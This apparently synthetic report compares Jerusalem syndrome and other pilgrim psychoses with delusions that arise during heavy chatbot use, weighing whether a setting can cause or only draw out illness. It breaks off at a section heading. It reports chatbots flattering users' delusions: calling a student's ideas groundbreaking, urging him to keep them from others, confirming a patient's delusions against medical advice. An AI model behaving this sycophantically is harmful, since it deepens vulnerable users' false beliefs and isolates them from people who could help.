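# What pilgrim psychoses suggest about delusions precipitated by chatbots

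## Psychosis, holy places and chatbots: the terms of the comparison

A pilgrim psychosis is a psychotic episode that begins, or first becomes obvious, during a visit to a holy place. Jerusalem is the best-known setting, but writers have also applied the idea to India and to the Way of Saint James, the pilgrim route to Santiago de Compostela. *Overwhelmed by beauty and faith* (Cisneros-Ceh, Esquivel-Heredia and colleagues, 2024), a review of psychiatric syndromes among travellers, puts the number of cases in Jerusalem at about 100 tourists a year, nearly 40% of whom needed admission to hospital. Psychiatrists there have argued for decades over whether the city can cause psychosis in a healthy person or only brings out an illness the visitor already had.

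A similar argument now surrounds AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some people who spend long hours with a chatbot come to believe that they have a cosmic mission, that the program is conscious, or that it loves them. Even if they are a tiny share of users, they may be numerous. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That is roughly 560,000 people (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, *An Echo Chamber of One*, 2026), but the estimate does not show how many of them had delusions connected with the chatbot.

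Families and doctors who face such a case need to know whether anyone is at risk or only people with a history of mental illness. They also need to know what removal should involve, meaning how to end a person's exposure to the setting, whether by a flight home from Jerusalem or by stopping or limiting chatbot use. Psychiatrists have long experience of sending pilgrims home and very little of taking people away from chatbots, which is the main reason to look at the older cases. But no published study compares pilgrims with chatbot users directly, so any conclusion carried from one group to the other is an inference from two separate literatures. Dramatic cases are overrepresented in both. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that striking chatbot cases are more likely to reach journalists and medical journals. In *Jerusalem Syndrome or Paranoid Schizophrenia?*, a letter published in 2000, the Israeli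 psychiatrists Kalian and Witztum remarked on how theatrical the Jerusalem cases are and how well they suit the media.

### Psychosis, delusion and mania

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, mainly marked by delusions, hallucinations (seeing or hearing things that others do not) or disordered thinking (noticeable as speech that wanders or makes no sense). It is not a diagnosis in itself. *Understanding Psychosis*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), lists several possible causes, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, severe depression, sleep deprivation, some prescription medicines and the misuse of alcohol or drugs. NIMH cites estimates that 15 to 100 people in every 100,000 develop psychosis each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users resemble the general population, 120,000 to 800,000 of them would develop psychosis each year even if the program had no effect.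 Psychosis in a heavy chatbot user may therefore be a coincidence.

A delusion is a fixed false belief, not shared by the person's culture, that survives clear evidence against it. Psychiatrists do not count a Christian's expectation that Christ will return to Jerusalem as a delusion, because a great many other people share it. A tourist's belief that he is Christ can count as one, because his culture does not share it. With chatbots the line is harder to draw. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a YouGov poll from July 2026 in which roughly 10% to 20% of US adults believed that AI systems are already conscious. Believing only that a chatbot is conscious is therefore a minority opinion, and any delusion lies in what the person adds to it, such as that she alone awakened the program or that it has chosen her.

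Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, are more sceptical of the textbook definition. They point out that a delusion can lack any one of the usual marks (certainty, resistance to evidence, impossible content), and that religious or conspiratorial conviction can look much the same from outside. They would also ask whether the person suffers or can no longer function, which helps with the clear cases but still leaves many uncertain.

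Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood, energy and activity, often with little sleep. It can include delusions, in which case it overlaps with psychosis. Some of what the press calls AI psychosis is mania of this kind. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of a large American medical centre and found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, and seven had schizophrenia.

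Some psychotic episodes clear within weeks, but the recovery does not always last. DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, calls an episode "brief psychotic disorder" if it lasts at least a day but less than a month and ends in a full return to earlier functioning. A stressful event often accompanies it, according to *Isolated high altitude psychosis, delirium at high altitude*, a paper on people who become psychotic on high mountains. In *Clinical outcomes in brief psychotic episodes*, Provenzani, Salazar de Pablo and colleagues (2021) pooled 94 samples with 15,729 patients and found that a quarter had another psychotic episode within about a year, and a third by three years or later. After four years or so, doctors had changed the diagnosis to schizophrenia or a closely related psychosis in 19%. If a pilgrim is well again a week after the flight home, nobody can tell from that week alone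 whether the episode was a single reaction to an extraordinary trip or the first sign of a lasting illness.

### Vulnerability and stress

The stress-vulnerability model, which Zubin and Spring proposed in 1977, is the standard account of why one person becomes psychotic and another does not. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) explains the model and applies it to chatbots. Everyone has some vulnerability, which may come from genes, early brain development, childhood trauma or habits of thought. Stress comes from outside. Psychosis begins when the stress exceeds what that person can adapt to, so a very vulnerable person may become psychotic after only a few sleepless nights, while a less vulnerable one can get through a bereavement and a lost job in the same month. Later versions add that long or repeated stress lowers the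 threshold.

Hudon and Stip argue that a chatbot can be an unusual stressor because it is available at every hour, reduces its user's sleep and can take the place of friends who would have objected. They propose testing whether hours of use, especially at night, predict symptoms more strongly in people with past trauma, poor sleep or mildly odd habits of thought.

The model does not settle the dispute over Jerusalem. It allows that someone with very little vulnerability could break down if the stress were great enough. But one can still reply that anyone who broke down must have had some unnoticed vulnerability, and evidence could not easily refute that. To limit this reply, this report uses narrower terms. *Predisposed* means that a person has a previous psychotic or mood disorder or another known risk factor, such as family history or drug use. An episode is *de novo* if it occurs in someone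 with no known disorder or risk factor of this kind.

Clinicians distinguish between what predisposes a person to an episode, what precipitates it (sets it off) and what perpetuates it (keeps it going). Take an invented pilgrim, Thomas, who is 29 and predisposed by his mother's bipolar disorder. He flies overnight to Israel, fasts, sleeps three hours in two days, and on his second evening in the Church of the Holy Sepulchre becomes certain that God has appointed him to warn the city. The lost sleep, the fast and the emotionally charged setting are the likely precipitants. He stays another ten days, preaching to anyone who stops to listen and hardly sleeping, which perpetuates the episode.

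Elena, an invented chatbot user, is 41 and had a severe depression in her twenties. She loses her job, lies awake at night and begins to ask a chatbot about an idea she has had in physics. Her old illness predisposes her, and the job loss and insomnia could precipitate an episode on their own. Perhaps the chatbot's praise for her theory still precipitated this one. Or perhaps she was already unwell on the night she began, and the chatbot's contribution was to agree with her for six weeks.

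If the chatbot only set off Elena's episode, taking it away may change little, because the episode is already under way, but if the chatbot keeps the episode going, taking it away should help. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a real patient, a man in his thirties, in whom drugs had set off a manic psychosis. The chatbot's replies then appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice, so the chatbot looks like a perpetuating factor in his case.

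Illness can also bring a person to the setting. Cisneros-Ceh and colleagues report the suggestion that many affected travellers already held a system of delusions when they planned the trip. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, think it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people into heavy chatbot use, which then makes them worse.

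### What the episodes look like

Doctors know the episodes in Jerusalem as Jerusalem syndrome. Its main symptom, according to a Polish review, *Jerusalem syndrome. Symptoms, course and cultural context* (2011), is that visitors identify with a character from the Bible and imitate that character's behaviour. *Jerusalem syndrome* (2000), by local psychiatrists, describes seven stages, which Cisneros-Ceh and colleagues retell. The visitor becomes tense and agitated, then wants to leave the group and walk the city alone. Next, the visitor feels an urge to be clean, and washes and cuts their nails repeatedly. The visitor then puts on white robes, shouts or sings psalms and religious songs, walks in procession to a holy place and preaches there, usually incoherently. The 2000 paper describes this sequence in visitors with no previous mental illness.

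Chatbot-associated delusions usually start more gradually. The person uses a chatbot for work or study, moves on to personal or philosophical questions, and comes to hold beliefs that the chatbot's replies have affirmed and expanded, in part through sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Au Yeung and colleagues identify three main themes in the reported cases: a spiritual awakening or messianic mission, contact with a sentient or godlike AI, and a romance that the user believes the AI returns. Grandiose beliefs outnumber persecutory ones. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) treats persecution and conspiracy as a separate theme, with examples such as a chatbot telling a user that the FBI was targeting them.

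*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 users whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, by their own or their families' account. All 19 wrote of the chatbot as sentient. At least 15 expressed romantic interest in it (the paper gives 15 in one place and 19 in another), and about half developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel. One tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. Many of the 19 came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so these proportions describe a selected group of severe cases. A log also cannot establish how firmly a user believed what they typed.

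Hallucinations are rare in the accounts of chatbot users. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* reports that the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and his team saw clear delusions in the cases they analysed, but no hallucinations or disordered thought. Au Yeung and colleagues find that when reports do mention apparent hallucinations, the users were mostly reading a "voice" or an intention into text on the screen. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes an exception, a 13-year-old girl who heard ancestors and politicians speak, but she also had a low fever, fluctuating confusion and seven days of total insomnia, any of which might explain the voices better than the chatbot does. The Jerusalem psychiatrists also found hallucinations unusual in the visitors they believed had been healthy.

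Some cases involving chatbots closely resemble pilgrim psychoses. Olisaeloka and colleagues mention a man who took up messianic beliefs, ritualised dress and public proclamations after intense chatbot use. But we can't conclude much from this resemblance. Nielsen and Osler recall an old distinction in psychiatry between the content of an experience and its form. A conviction that the neighbours are spying occurs in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatment. Two people who each believe they are the Messiah may likewise have different illnesses.

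### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

"AI psychosis" is a popular label that does not appear in the diagnostic manuals. Au Yeung and colleagues see some benefit in making the label official. A familiar name might prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbots, and agreed criteria would let researchers and regulators count cases. They also think the cases may be partly new. People have had delusions about machines for over a century, but earlier machines did not help to elaborate the delusions.

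The first objection is to the word "psychosis", since most reports describe delusions and little else. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom rather than a diagnosis. Nielsen and Osler object that the label groups unlike conditions together, citing a 2025 definition, from a paper also led by Au Yeung, that covered any adverse psychological or psychiatric symptom that began or worsened after intense or prolonged use of an AI system. Under that definition, someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after a month of using a chatbot has AI psychosis, even without losing touch with reality.

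"AI psychosis" also hints that the AI caused the psychosis, and "AI-induced psychosis" comes close to saying so. Tong and colleagues keep "induced" but say they don't mean it causally, although the word normally implies a cause. Hudon and Stip use "AI psychosis" as a descriptive label and disclaim any causal conclusion.

From here on, *chatbot-associated delusion* means a delusion that arises or worsens during intense chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it. The term excludes delusions that involve AI in people with no documented chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues found 28 further patients of this kind and rightly kept them separate. The term also excludes mania without delusions and emotional dependence on a chatbot without any false belief, both of which people now sometimes call AI psychosis.

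### Three views of the setting

*Jerusalem syndrome* takes the view that a setting can make a healthy person psychotic, in this case through religious excitement near the holy places. Kalian and Witztum hold that the setting brings out an existing illness, since the affected travellers' morbid ideas "started elsewhere". *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) develops the newer view that a chatbot, unlike a place, takes part in the delusion by answering the user and building on what the user has said.

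## The view that a setting can make a healthy person psychotic

Most of the evidence that a holy place can make a healthy person psychotic comes from a single hospital. From 1980 psychiatrists in Jerusalem saw growing numbers of tourists who became psychotic after arriving, and they decided to send all of them to the Kfar Shaul Mental Health Centre. By 1993 the centre had received 1,200 tourists whose severe mental problems its doctors attributed to the city, and had admitted 470 of them. Yair Bar-El, the hospital's director, and several colleagues described these patients in *Jerusalem syndrome*. If the tourists had gone to several hospitals, the doctors at each would have seen only a few and could easily have missed the pattern.

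### The patients at Kfar Shaul

Bar-El's team sorted the visitors by their state of mind before the journey. Type I visitors already had a psychotic illness, usually schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, which made them travel. Most came alone and with a mission. One, a Protestant from South America, planned to destroy the Islamic holy places, replace them with Jewish ones, and then destroy those too, to start the war of Gog and Magog, expose the Antichrist and bring Christ back. He gutted one of the city's holiest mosques, and the psychiatrists who examined him for the court judged him unfit to stand trial. Other type I visitors believed they were biblical characters, such as an American who thought he was Samson, or hoped that prayers at the holy sites would cure them. Neither side of the dispute thinks that Jerusalem made these people ill.

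Type II visitors have a personality disorder or a fixed idea but are not psychotic. Many belong to small groups, usually of about 20 people at most, that settle in or near Jerusalem to bring about the resurrection of the dead or the return of Christ. Bar-El's team suspected that type II was relatively common, but such people rarely see a psychiatrist. The team knew of only three group members whom doctors had examined. A court had ordered the examinations after a violent quarrel with neighbours, and all three people had personality disorders.

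The paper's example of a lone type II visitor is a 45-year-old German academic who needed to find the true religion and could not explain why. He studied the branches of Christianity for five years, then the ancient religions of Persia, China and Japan, and then took leave to study Judaism in Jerusalem. He rejected them all in favour of Christianity as it was "before Peter and Paul ruined it", and began to preach this around the city. In the Church of the Holy Sepulchre, he shouted at the priests that they were pagans, fought with them and started smashing statues. A court sent him to Kfar Shaul, where experienced psychiatrists found no disorder, and a follow-up three years later found none either. He fits the classification awkwardly, because the doctors described him as being as healthy as any tourist and he counts as type II only because he arrived with an idea.

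The argument that Jerusalem can unbalance a healthy person rests on type III, for which the team set three criteria:

- The visitor has no history of psychiatric illness, which the team spelled out as no earlier psychotic episode, no serious problems at work or in the family, and no drug use.
- The visitor comes as an ordinary tourist without any special purpose, usually with friends or relatives and often on an organised tour of several Mediterranean countries.
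- After arriving, the visitor has an acute psychotic reaction that runs through the seven stages, from agitation to the sermon in a holy place.

The team counted 42 such people in 13 years, or about three a year. They made up 3.5% of the tourists whom other doctors, guides and police sent to the hospital.

The requirement of an ordinary holiday helps exclude people who travelled because they were already ill. A man with a delusional mission may choose Jerusalem because of his illness, in which case his breakdown there is no evidence that the city caused it. Illness is probably not why a man signs up with his wife for two weeks of Greek temples and biblical sites.

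### Forty Protestants, a Catholic and a Jew

The 42 had much in common. Forty were Protestants from what Bar-El's team called "ultra-religious families", which read the Bible together at least once a week and searched it for answers to their problems. Of the other two, one was Catholic and one was Jewish but had passed as a Protestant to survive the Second World War.

Abramowitz reports in *The Jerusalem Syndrome* that 66% of the 470 tourists admitted to Kfar Shaul were Jews and 33% were Christians. If the 42 type III patients were just ordinary psychotic tourists whose earlier illness the doctors had missed, about 28 of them should have been Jews at the same ratio. Only one was, and he had lived as a Protestant. This is probably the best evidence for the view, although Bar-El's team did not draw the comparison.

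However, the criteria may have produced some of the difference. To count as type III, a visitor had to sing psalms or hymns, put on a white gown and preach. A devout Protestant in distress may be more likely to do that than a Jewish tourist who was equally healthy before the trip and became equally psychotic at the Western Wall. Also, no one compared the 42 with the other members of their tour groups. If the tours consist mostly of church groups, most of those who fall ill on a tour will be churchgoers, whatever the cause.

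The team's model case is a Swiss lawyer on a three-week group tour, with a week each in Greece, Israel and Egypt. He had been healthy and enjoyed Greece. The syndrome began on his first night in Jerusalem, and he went through all seven stages before recovering within the week. The week in Greece is a rough control, since he was already travelling with the same group, in hotels and far from home, and he stayed well. Jet lag can't explain much, because Greece and Israel are only an hour ahead of Switzerland. But the episode might have been coming anyway and begun in Jerusalem by coincidence, and the team presumably chose this patient out of 42 because he fitted so well.

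Bar-El and his colleagues proposed that a childhood spent with the Bible leaves an idealised, largely unconscious picture of Jerusalem, and that some visitors cannot cope when they meet the real city. On this account, the psychosis, and above all the sermon calling on humanity to live more simply and morally, is an attempt to reconcile the two. Type III visitors would then have a kind of vulnerability in their upbringing, though not an illness or anything a doctor would normally record as a risk factor.

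The timing is a problem for this explanation. Abramowitz reports that symptoms generally appeared on the second day, and the Swiss lawyer's began on the first night, when he can have seen little of the real Jerusalem. The same paper attributes type III to religious excitement near the holy places. Excitement could work that fast, but it is nearly the opposite of disappointment, and the team did not explain how the two fit together.

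If the gap between the imagined city and the real one causes the breakdown, people who already know what the city looks like should be safer. Gregory Katz, a co-author of the paper, later gave an account roughly consistent with this. He told Schleicher (2013), in *Religious madness*, that cases had been falling for ten years, and he credited the internet, because tourists now look everything up before they leave. Yet he also believed that pastors and Christian groups were caring for most of the remaining sufferers, in which case his hospital would see fewer of them even if the total had not changed. Bar-El had earlier feared up to 40,000 cases among the four million tourists expected in 2000, but nothing like that happened.

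Bar-El's team acknowledged that their work is a description drawn from clinical experience, not a research study, and that it lacks follow-up information. They sent questionnaires to all 42 patients, but nobody completed one. Four wrote back only to say that they felt well and to thank the hospital. Telephone calls were also unsuccessful. Most patients had been too ashamed to discuss the episode even at the time, though a few spoke of "something opening up inside them". The theory of the idealised city is therefore the doctors' interpretation, based on little that the patients told them. Kalian and Witztum (2000), in *Comments on Jerusalem syndrome*, complained that the typology had no supporting epidemiological data.

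It is also unclear how strictly doctors applied the type III label. The 2000 paper describes type III patients as knowing who they are, giving their real names and later remembering everything. In Christian Today's *Come to Jerusalem, see the messiah*, Katz illustrates the syndrome with a 35-year-old woman who believed she was the Virgin Mary after three or four nights without sleep, and says that sufferers usually remember nothing afterwards. If two of the paper's authors would apply the label to different patients, the count of 42 is less reliable than it appears.

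### A Danish student and ChatGPT

The closest chatbot counterpart to a type III pilgrim is a man in his twenties. Danish psychiatrists, including Søren Dinesen Østergaard, described him in a case report in August 2026. He had never had a manic or depressive episode, took no drugs and drank little. His family had no history of mental illness. He had friends and a girlfriend, was close to his parents, and was finishing a master's thesis. Until then he had used ChatGPT only for everyday tasks.

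About three months before he entered hospital, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. The answers struck him as uncannily accurate ("It felt as though it knew me"), and he began writing to it far more. Over roughly four weeks he developed elaborate delusions. He believed that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, which he and ChatGPT called "the Herd", and that it was rooted in a force as old as the universe. He also believed that the movement could predict the stock market, and that he would use this power to protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT called his ideas groundbreaking, connected them with events in the news and urged him not to share them with people who did not understand him.

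His family first noticed a marked change on a trip eight weeks before his admission. He was elated, talked more and slept less than usual, and worried about the state of the world. He saw a psychologist occasionally and seemed to improve slightly, but his symptoms worsened again in the last week. He sensed that something huge was about to happen on the markets and wandered the grounds of the Danish parliament for two days, until the security service asked him to leave. He yelled from his balcony at night. He compared himself to Winston Churchill and believed that politicians were appealing to him through the media. His family took him to a psychiatric emergency department on the day he contacted several politicians to offer his help. His doctors eventually diagnosed a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

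While he was using ChatGPT, he was also working on his thesis, a close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. The psychiatrists describe him as "merely going through a stressful time", which seems too mild. On the stress-vulnerability model, the stress of those months might have set off an episode in a moderately vulnerable person even without a chatbot. Sleep loss is a weaker alternative explanation here than in most manic episodes. His family thought he slept less on the trip, but his smartwatch showed that he generally got about eight hours a night.

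The psychiatrists concede that they cannot know what would have happened without ChatGPT, but they "fully agree" with the patient, who is certain that he would not have fallen ill. They conclude that chatbot-related delusions may arise de novo in people with little biological, psychological or social predisposition. Their evidence for this is better than that in most such reports. The patient's treating psychiatrist read the entire chat log, so the account of ChatGPT's part does not depend on the patient's memory. The order of events also fits their conclusion, since the diary came first, the delusions developed over the next month, and his behaviour changed after that.

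But the case became known because the patient contacted a newspaper. At the emergency department he had mentioned that some of his ideas came up in conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody pursued it. About six months after his discharge, he read an article on chatbots and delusions in the newspaper *Weekendavisen*, whose reporters had looked for a Danish example and found none. He contacted the journalist, who interviewed his psychiatrist, and the log came to light only after that. A patient who blamed his illness on his parents' diagnoses would not have written to the newspaper, so the case did not reach the psychiatrists at random.

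Østergaard had also expected a case like this. In 2023 he warned that chatbots might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis, and imagined a user who stays up all night with a chatbot and then emails Al Gore a plan to save the planet. In a later editorial, *Chatbots and delusions*, he suggested that chatbots may have a specific effect on mania. He deserves credit for the prediction, since the Danish student's messages to politicians closely resemble the email to Gore. But the prediction also gave him a reason to see this patient as confirming it. His 2023 warning was about people prone to psychosis, and the claim that a chatbot could produce delusions in someone without that proneness is bolder.

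Even if both reports are right that healthy people can break down, the Danish case gives little support to Bar-El's explanation, in which pilgrims broke down because Jerusalem differed from the city they had imagined. ChatGPT didn't contradict the student on anything that mattered, and he found the exchange exhilarating. His experience was closer to the religious excitement described in the Jerusalem paper than to the disappointment, if anything in that paper applies to him.

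### What a clean history can establish

People who go on to have bipolar disorder or schizophrenia for life also have no history of psychosis before their first episode, so a clean record cannot by itself distinguish a reaction to the setting from the start of an illness that was coming anyway. The Danish patient was at a common age for such an illness to start. *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide* (Solmi, Radua and colleagues, 2021) combined 192 studies and found that onset peaks at 19.5 years for bipolar disorder and 20.5 for schizophrenia. The pilgrims may be better evidence of a reaction to the setting, since Katz told Christian Today that most of them are middle-aged, and three-quarters of people with schizophrenia have fallen ill by 35. Their age is weaker evidence against bipolar disorder, because a quarter of cases begin after 49.

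A clean family history is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Sletved, Maiggaard and colleagues (2022), in *Familial load of psychiatric disorders and overall functioning*, interviewed 388 people in the Copenhagen area who had recently been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. About 35% knew of no parent, sibling or child with any psychiatric disorder, and only 15.5% had a close relative with bipolar disorder. The researchers counted relatives as healthy when their psychiatric history was uncertain, so the real share without a family history may be smaller.

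Danish registers show a similar pattern. Bergink, Larsen and colleagues (2016), in *Childhood adverse life events and parental psychopathology as risk factors*, followed nearly a million people born in Denmark, none past the age of 34, and found 2,235 with bipolar disorder. Only 712 of these had a parent with a registered psychiatric diagnosis. In 1,549 of them, the first registered episode was mania or hypomania, its milder form, with no recorded depression before it. The registers miss people whom only a family doctor treated. A parent's illness raises the risk by about three and a half times when the child faced no other adversity, so people with healthy parents are less likely to develop the disorder. Still, a young Dane with a first manic episode, no earlier diagnosis and healthy parents is a fairly ordinary bipolar patient, whether or not they used ChatGPT.

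"No history" can also mean that nobody noticed anything. In *Clinical characteristic of prodromal symptoms between bipolar I and II disorder*, a study of Chinese patients, about 80% recalled early signs before their first manic or hypomanic episode. The true figure could be lower, because people who know that they later became manic may read too much into an energetic month. Still, the Danish student might already have been showing an early sign when he gave a chatbot 200 pages of his diary. The diary could help settle whether he was already changing, because it is a long record of his thinking from before the delusions, which hardly any other patient can offer. The psychiatrists do not say whether they searched it for such signs.

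A more careful history often reveals a predisposition. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old American medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. She began to use ChatGPT after 36 hours without sleep, and during another sleepless night she became convinced that her dead brother, a software engineer, had left a digital version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Her records showed depression, an anxiety disorder and a prescribed stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and she described a lifelong tendency to magical thinking. Her first psychosis was therefore not de novo, because she was predisposed to it, though a journalist might have described her as a healthy woman with no history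 of psychosis.

Pierre and colleagues suspect that press accounts of healthy users often leave out details like these. Their list of what a doctor might miss includes mild or undiagnosed psychotic and mood disorders, recent stress, cannabis, caffeine, belief in the paranormal, and a willingness to suspend disbelief. The last three are so common that if they counted as predispositions, almost no episode could be called de novo. The Danish student had recent stress but, as far as anyone found, nothing else on the list, so his episode was de novo by any usable standard.

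Nobody can say the same with confidence of the 42 pilgrims. The first criterion for type III covers the visitor's own past but not mental illness among relatives, which is the best-known risk factor. The paper also does not explain how the doctors checked what they were told, and a tourist's medical records are in another country. Bar-El had once been more cautious, speaking of travellers with "no recorded psychiatric histories" in an interview for *What Makes 'Samson' Run Amok?* (Haberman, 1992). Jordan Scher, another Jerusalem psychiatrist, told Haberman that no victim arrives normal, but the article gives no evidence for that either.

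Even if all 42 had been healthy before their trip, their number alone would not show that Jerusalem made them psychotic. Kalian and Witztum put the number of tourists at almost two million a year. If each stayed a week and had the ordinary risk of psychosis that NIMH cites, about 6 to 38 a year would become psychotic during their visit by coincidence. With half as many tourists, the range would be 3 to 19. Bar-El's team found about three type III cases a year. The calculation is crude, since people who are well enough to travel may have a lower risk than average, and the team counted only episodes with all seven stages. Still, it means that the evidence for the city's influence has to come from patterns that coincidence would not produce, such as 40 of the 42 being Protestant and the breakdowns starting within a day or two of arrival.

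## The view that the setting draws out an illness already present

Kalian and Witztum think that Bar-El's team mistook the place where an illness became visible for the place where it began. In their view, the travellers bring their morbid ideas with them, Jerusalem gives those ideas content and a place to be acted out, and doctors in the city are seeing a chronic mental illness get worse. For example, a man might believe for two years that he is a prophet but say so little about it in his home town that nobody calls a doctor. In Jerusalem, the centre of the world in his religion, he might put on a robe and preach, and the police might take him to Kfar Shaul hospital by evening.

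This account can explain the patterns that seemed to support Bar-El's team. The imagined prophet breaks down within a day or two of landing because he has been waiting to arrive. If religion shapes how an illness looks, that would also explain why so many of the 42 were devout Protestants. But it fits the Swiss lawyer poorly. He was on a package tour with no known mission, and his doctors reported that he was still healthy six years later. The symptoms of a chronic illness would probably have returned by then.

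Denis Michael Rohan, a young Australian who tried to burn down the Al-Aqsa Mosque in August 1969, fits much better. *The mysteries of the Jerusalem Syndrome*, Israel Hayom's interview with Kalian and Witztum about their book on such visitors, recounts his case. Rohan had his first divine revelation in Australia, after his marriage failed. The same year he took pills, overturned his car and spent several months in a psychiatric hospital. He then immersed himself in religious study and concluded he must build the Temple and become a king. He reached Israel in March 1969 and kept receiving signs that convinced him he had to destroy the mosque first. Israel deported him in 1974, and he stayed in hospital in Australia until he died in 1995. His illness began years before he saw Jerusalem and lasted long after he left, and the city mainly gave him a target. Bar-El's team would have agreed, since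 Rohan is plainly a type I visitor.

Witztum uses "psycho-geography" for the way a famous place supplies a theme, such as beauty in Florence, power at the White House, or holiness and redemption in Jerusalem. The theme can affect behaviour as well as belief. *"Spiritual starvation" in a holy space*, by Kalian, Catinari and colleagues, describes two religious tourists who starved themselves on the streets of Jerusalem until doctors admitted them against their will. The paper interprets the fasting as an "idiom of distress", a way of expressing suffering that the sufferer's own group understands, because some religious groups regard fasting as holy.

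Kalian and Witztum also argue that the problem is small. They put admissions at about 50 a year among almost two million tourists, or one in 40,000, and say that other major cities have more trouble with disturbed visitors. One article they cite is titled *Psychiatric tourism is overloading London beds*. They add that the new millennium had brought no significant rise in admissions, although they wrote before the end of 2000. These comparisons are evidence against a strong effect of Jerusalem on visitors, since one would expect such an effect to make its hospitals busier than London's, and busiest at the millennium. But the comparisons would not reveal an effect as small as the one Bar-El's team claimed, which was only about three type III cases a year.

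### The 1991 study

Kalian and Witztum had once studied these patients with Bar-El. All three co-wrote *Psychiatric hospitalization of tourists in Jerusalem* (1991), which reported that about 50 tourists a year entered hospital after psychotic episodes, most of them from religious backgrounds. According to its abstract, Jerusalem's place in Judaism and Christianity "appears to influence the nature of the delusionary experiences". Both sides could still accept this claim, which is about what the patients believed.

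Haberman reported the study's main figures in the New York Times in May 1992. Witztum had examined 177 patients at Kfar Shaul, of whom 89 filled out questionnaires. He explained that people who believe they are messiahs tend not to stay and fill out forms. Most of the patients were unmarried, in their twenties and thirties, and from North America or Western Europe. Men outnumbered women by nearly two to one. Patients with a psychiatric history outnumbered those without one by four to one.

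The finding that four in five patients had a psychiatric history is the best evidence for Kalian and Witztum's view, but it leaves one in five unexplained. That is about 18 of the 89 patients who answered or 35 of all 177, and Haberman does not say which group the ratio describes. The true share with a history may be higher, because the patients who were too ill or too suspicious to fill out a form were probably among the sicker ones, and a hospital in Jerusalem could easily miss records kept abroad. However, a psychiatric history need not mean a chronic psychosis. For example, a woman who once took medicine for panic attacks has a history, but delusions she later had in Jerusalem would not be a worsening of her panic attacks.

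Even by Bar-El's criteria, most patients without a psychiatric history do not have the pure syndrome. If the four-to-one ratio held for all 470 tourists whom Kfar Shaul admitted between 1980 and 1993, about 94 of them had no history. Bar-El's team counted only 42 people as type III, the pure syndrome. More than half of the 94 would therefore have had something else, most likely the first episode of an ordinary illness, which typically comes at about the age of the patients in the 1991 study.

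Jordan Scher, the Jerusalem psychiatrist who said that no victim arrives normal, goes further than Kalian and Witztum. They write of "mainly" psychotic visitors, and Kalian told Israel Hayom that healthy people "usually" do not get the syndrome. Scher allows no exceptions, so he has to assume that every patient in the remaining fifth had an undetected illness. He may have generalized from his own patients, who included young Jews from abroad whose families had sent them to Jerusalem in the hope that religion would steady them. Many of them ended up wandering the streets.

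Scher also told Haberman that no victim is normal on leaving. Bar-El answered that most recover within days and then go home, but conceded that serious follow-up studies were rare. Follow-up would show which of them is right, but Katz told the German broadcaster DW that a conclusive study was becoming less likely.

### The reply from Kfar Shaul

The two camps argued most directly over one man. In August 2000 doctors at Kfar Shaul published a case report on a patient who went through the whole Jerusalem sequence and also had paranoid delusions about a "Jerusalem syndrome organization". Kalian and Witztum objected that he simply had paranoid schizophrenia that had worsened, and that his religious background had influenced his delusions.

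In their reply to Kalian and Witztum, the Kfar Shaul psychiatrists accepted that the man had schizophrenia but maintained that he also had Jerusalem syndrome. A syndrome is a group of symptoms that occur together, and different illnesses can produce the same one. They argued that Jerusalem syndrome can appear within another psychiatric disorder, as it did in this man, or in someone with no other disorder. They did not dispute that culture and religion shape the symptoms, but they insisted that being near the holy places had triggered his. They also pointed out that their critics had once written of travellers who "had a psychotic episode while visiting Jerusalem".

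The reply answers the objection about this patient, since someone with schizophrenia can also have a recognisable pattern of symptoms. It gives much less support to the claim that healthy people get the syndrome. The Kfar Shaul doctors said they saw such patients regularly, but offered no new cases or data. The quotation from their critics also adds little support, because a psychotic episode that happens in Jerusalem can have another cause.

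The two sides agree more than their letters suggest. Kalian and Witztum deny that the city is a "pathogenic factor", yet Kalian told Israel Hayom that for people with a history of mental illness, being there "acts as a catalyst", which in this sense means a precipitant. Bar-El told the American radio programme The Savvy Traveler (2000) that people in the first two groups bring their ideas with them and that only "a little third group" arrive completely sane. Both sides accept that most of the visitors were unwell beforehand and that Jerusalem can set off an episode in someone who is already ill. They still disagree about whether the third group exists, and about whether its members had a passing reaction or the start of something chronic.

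### Ill people who seek out the setting

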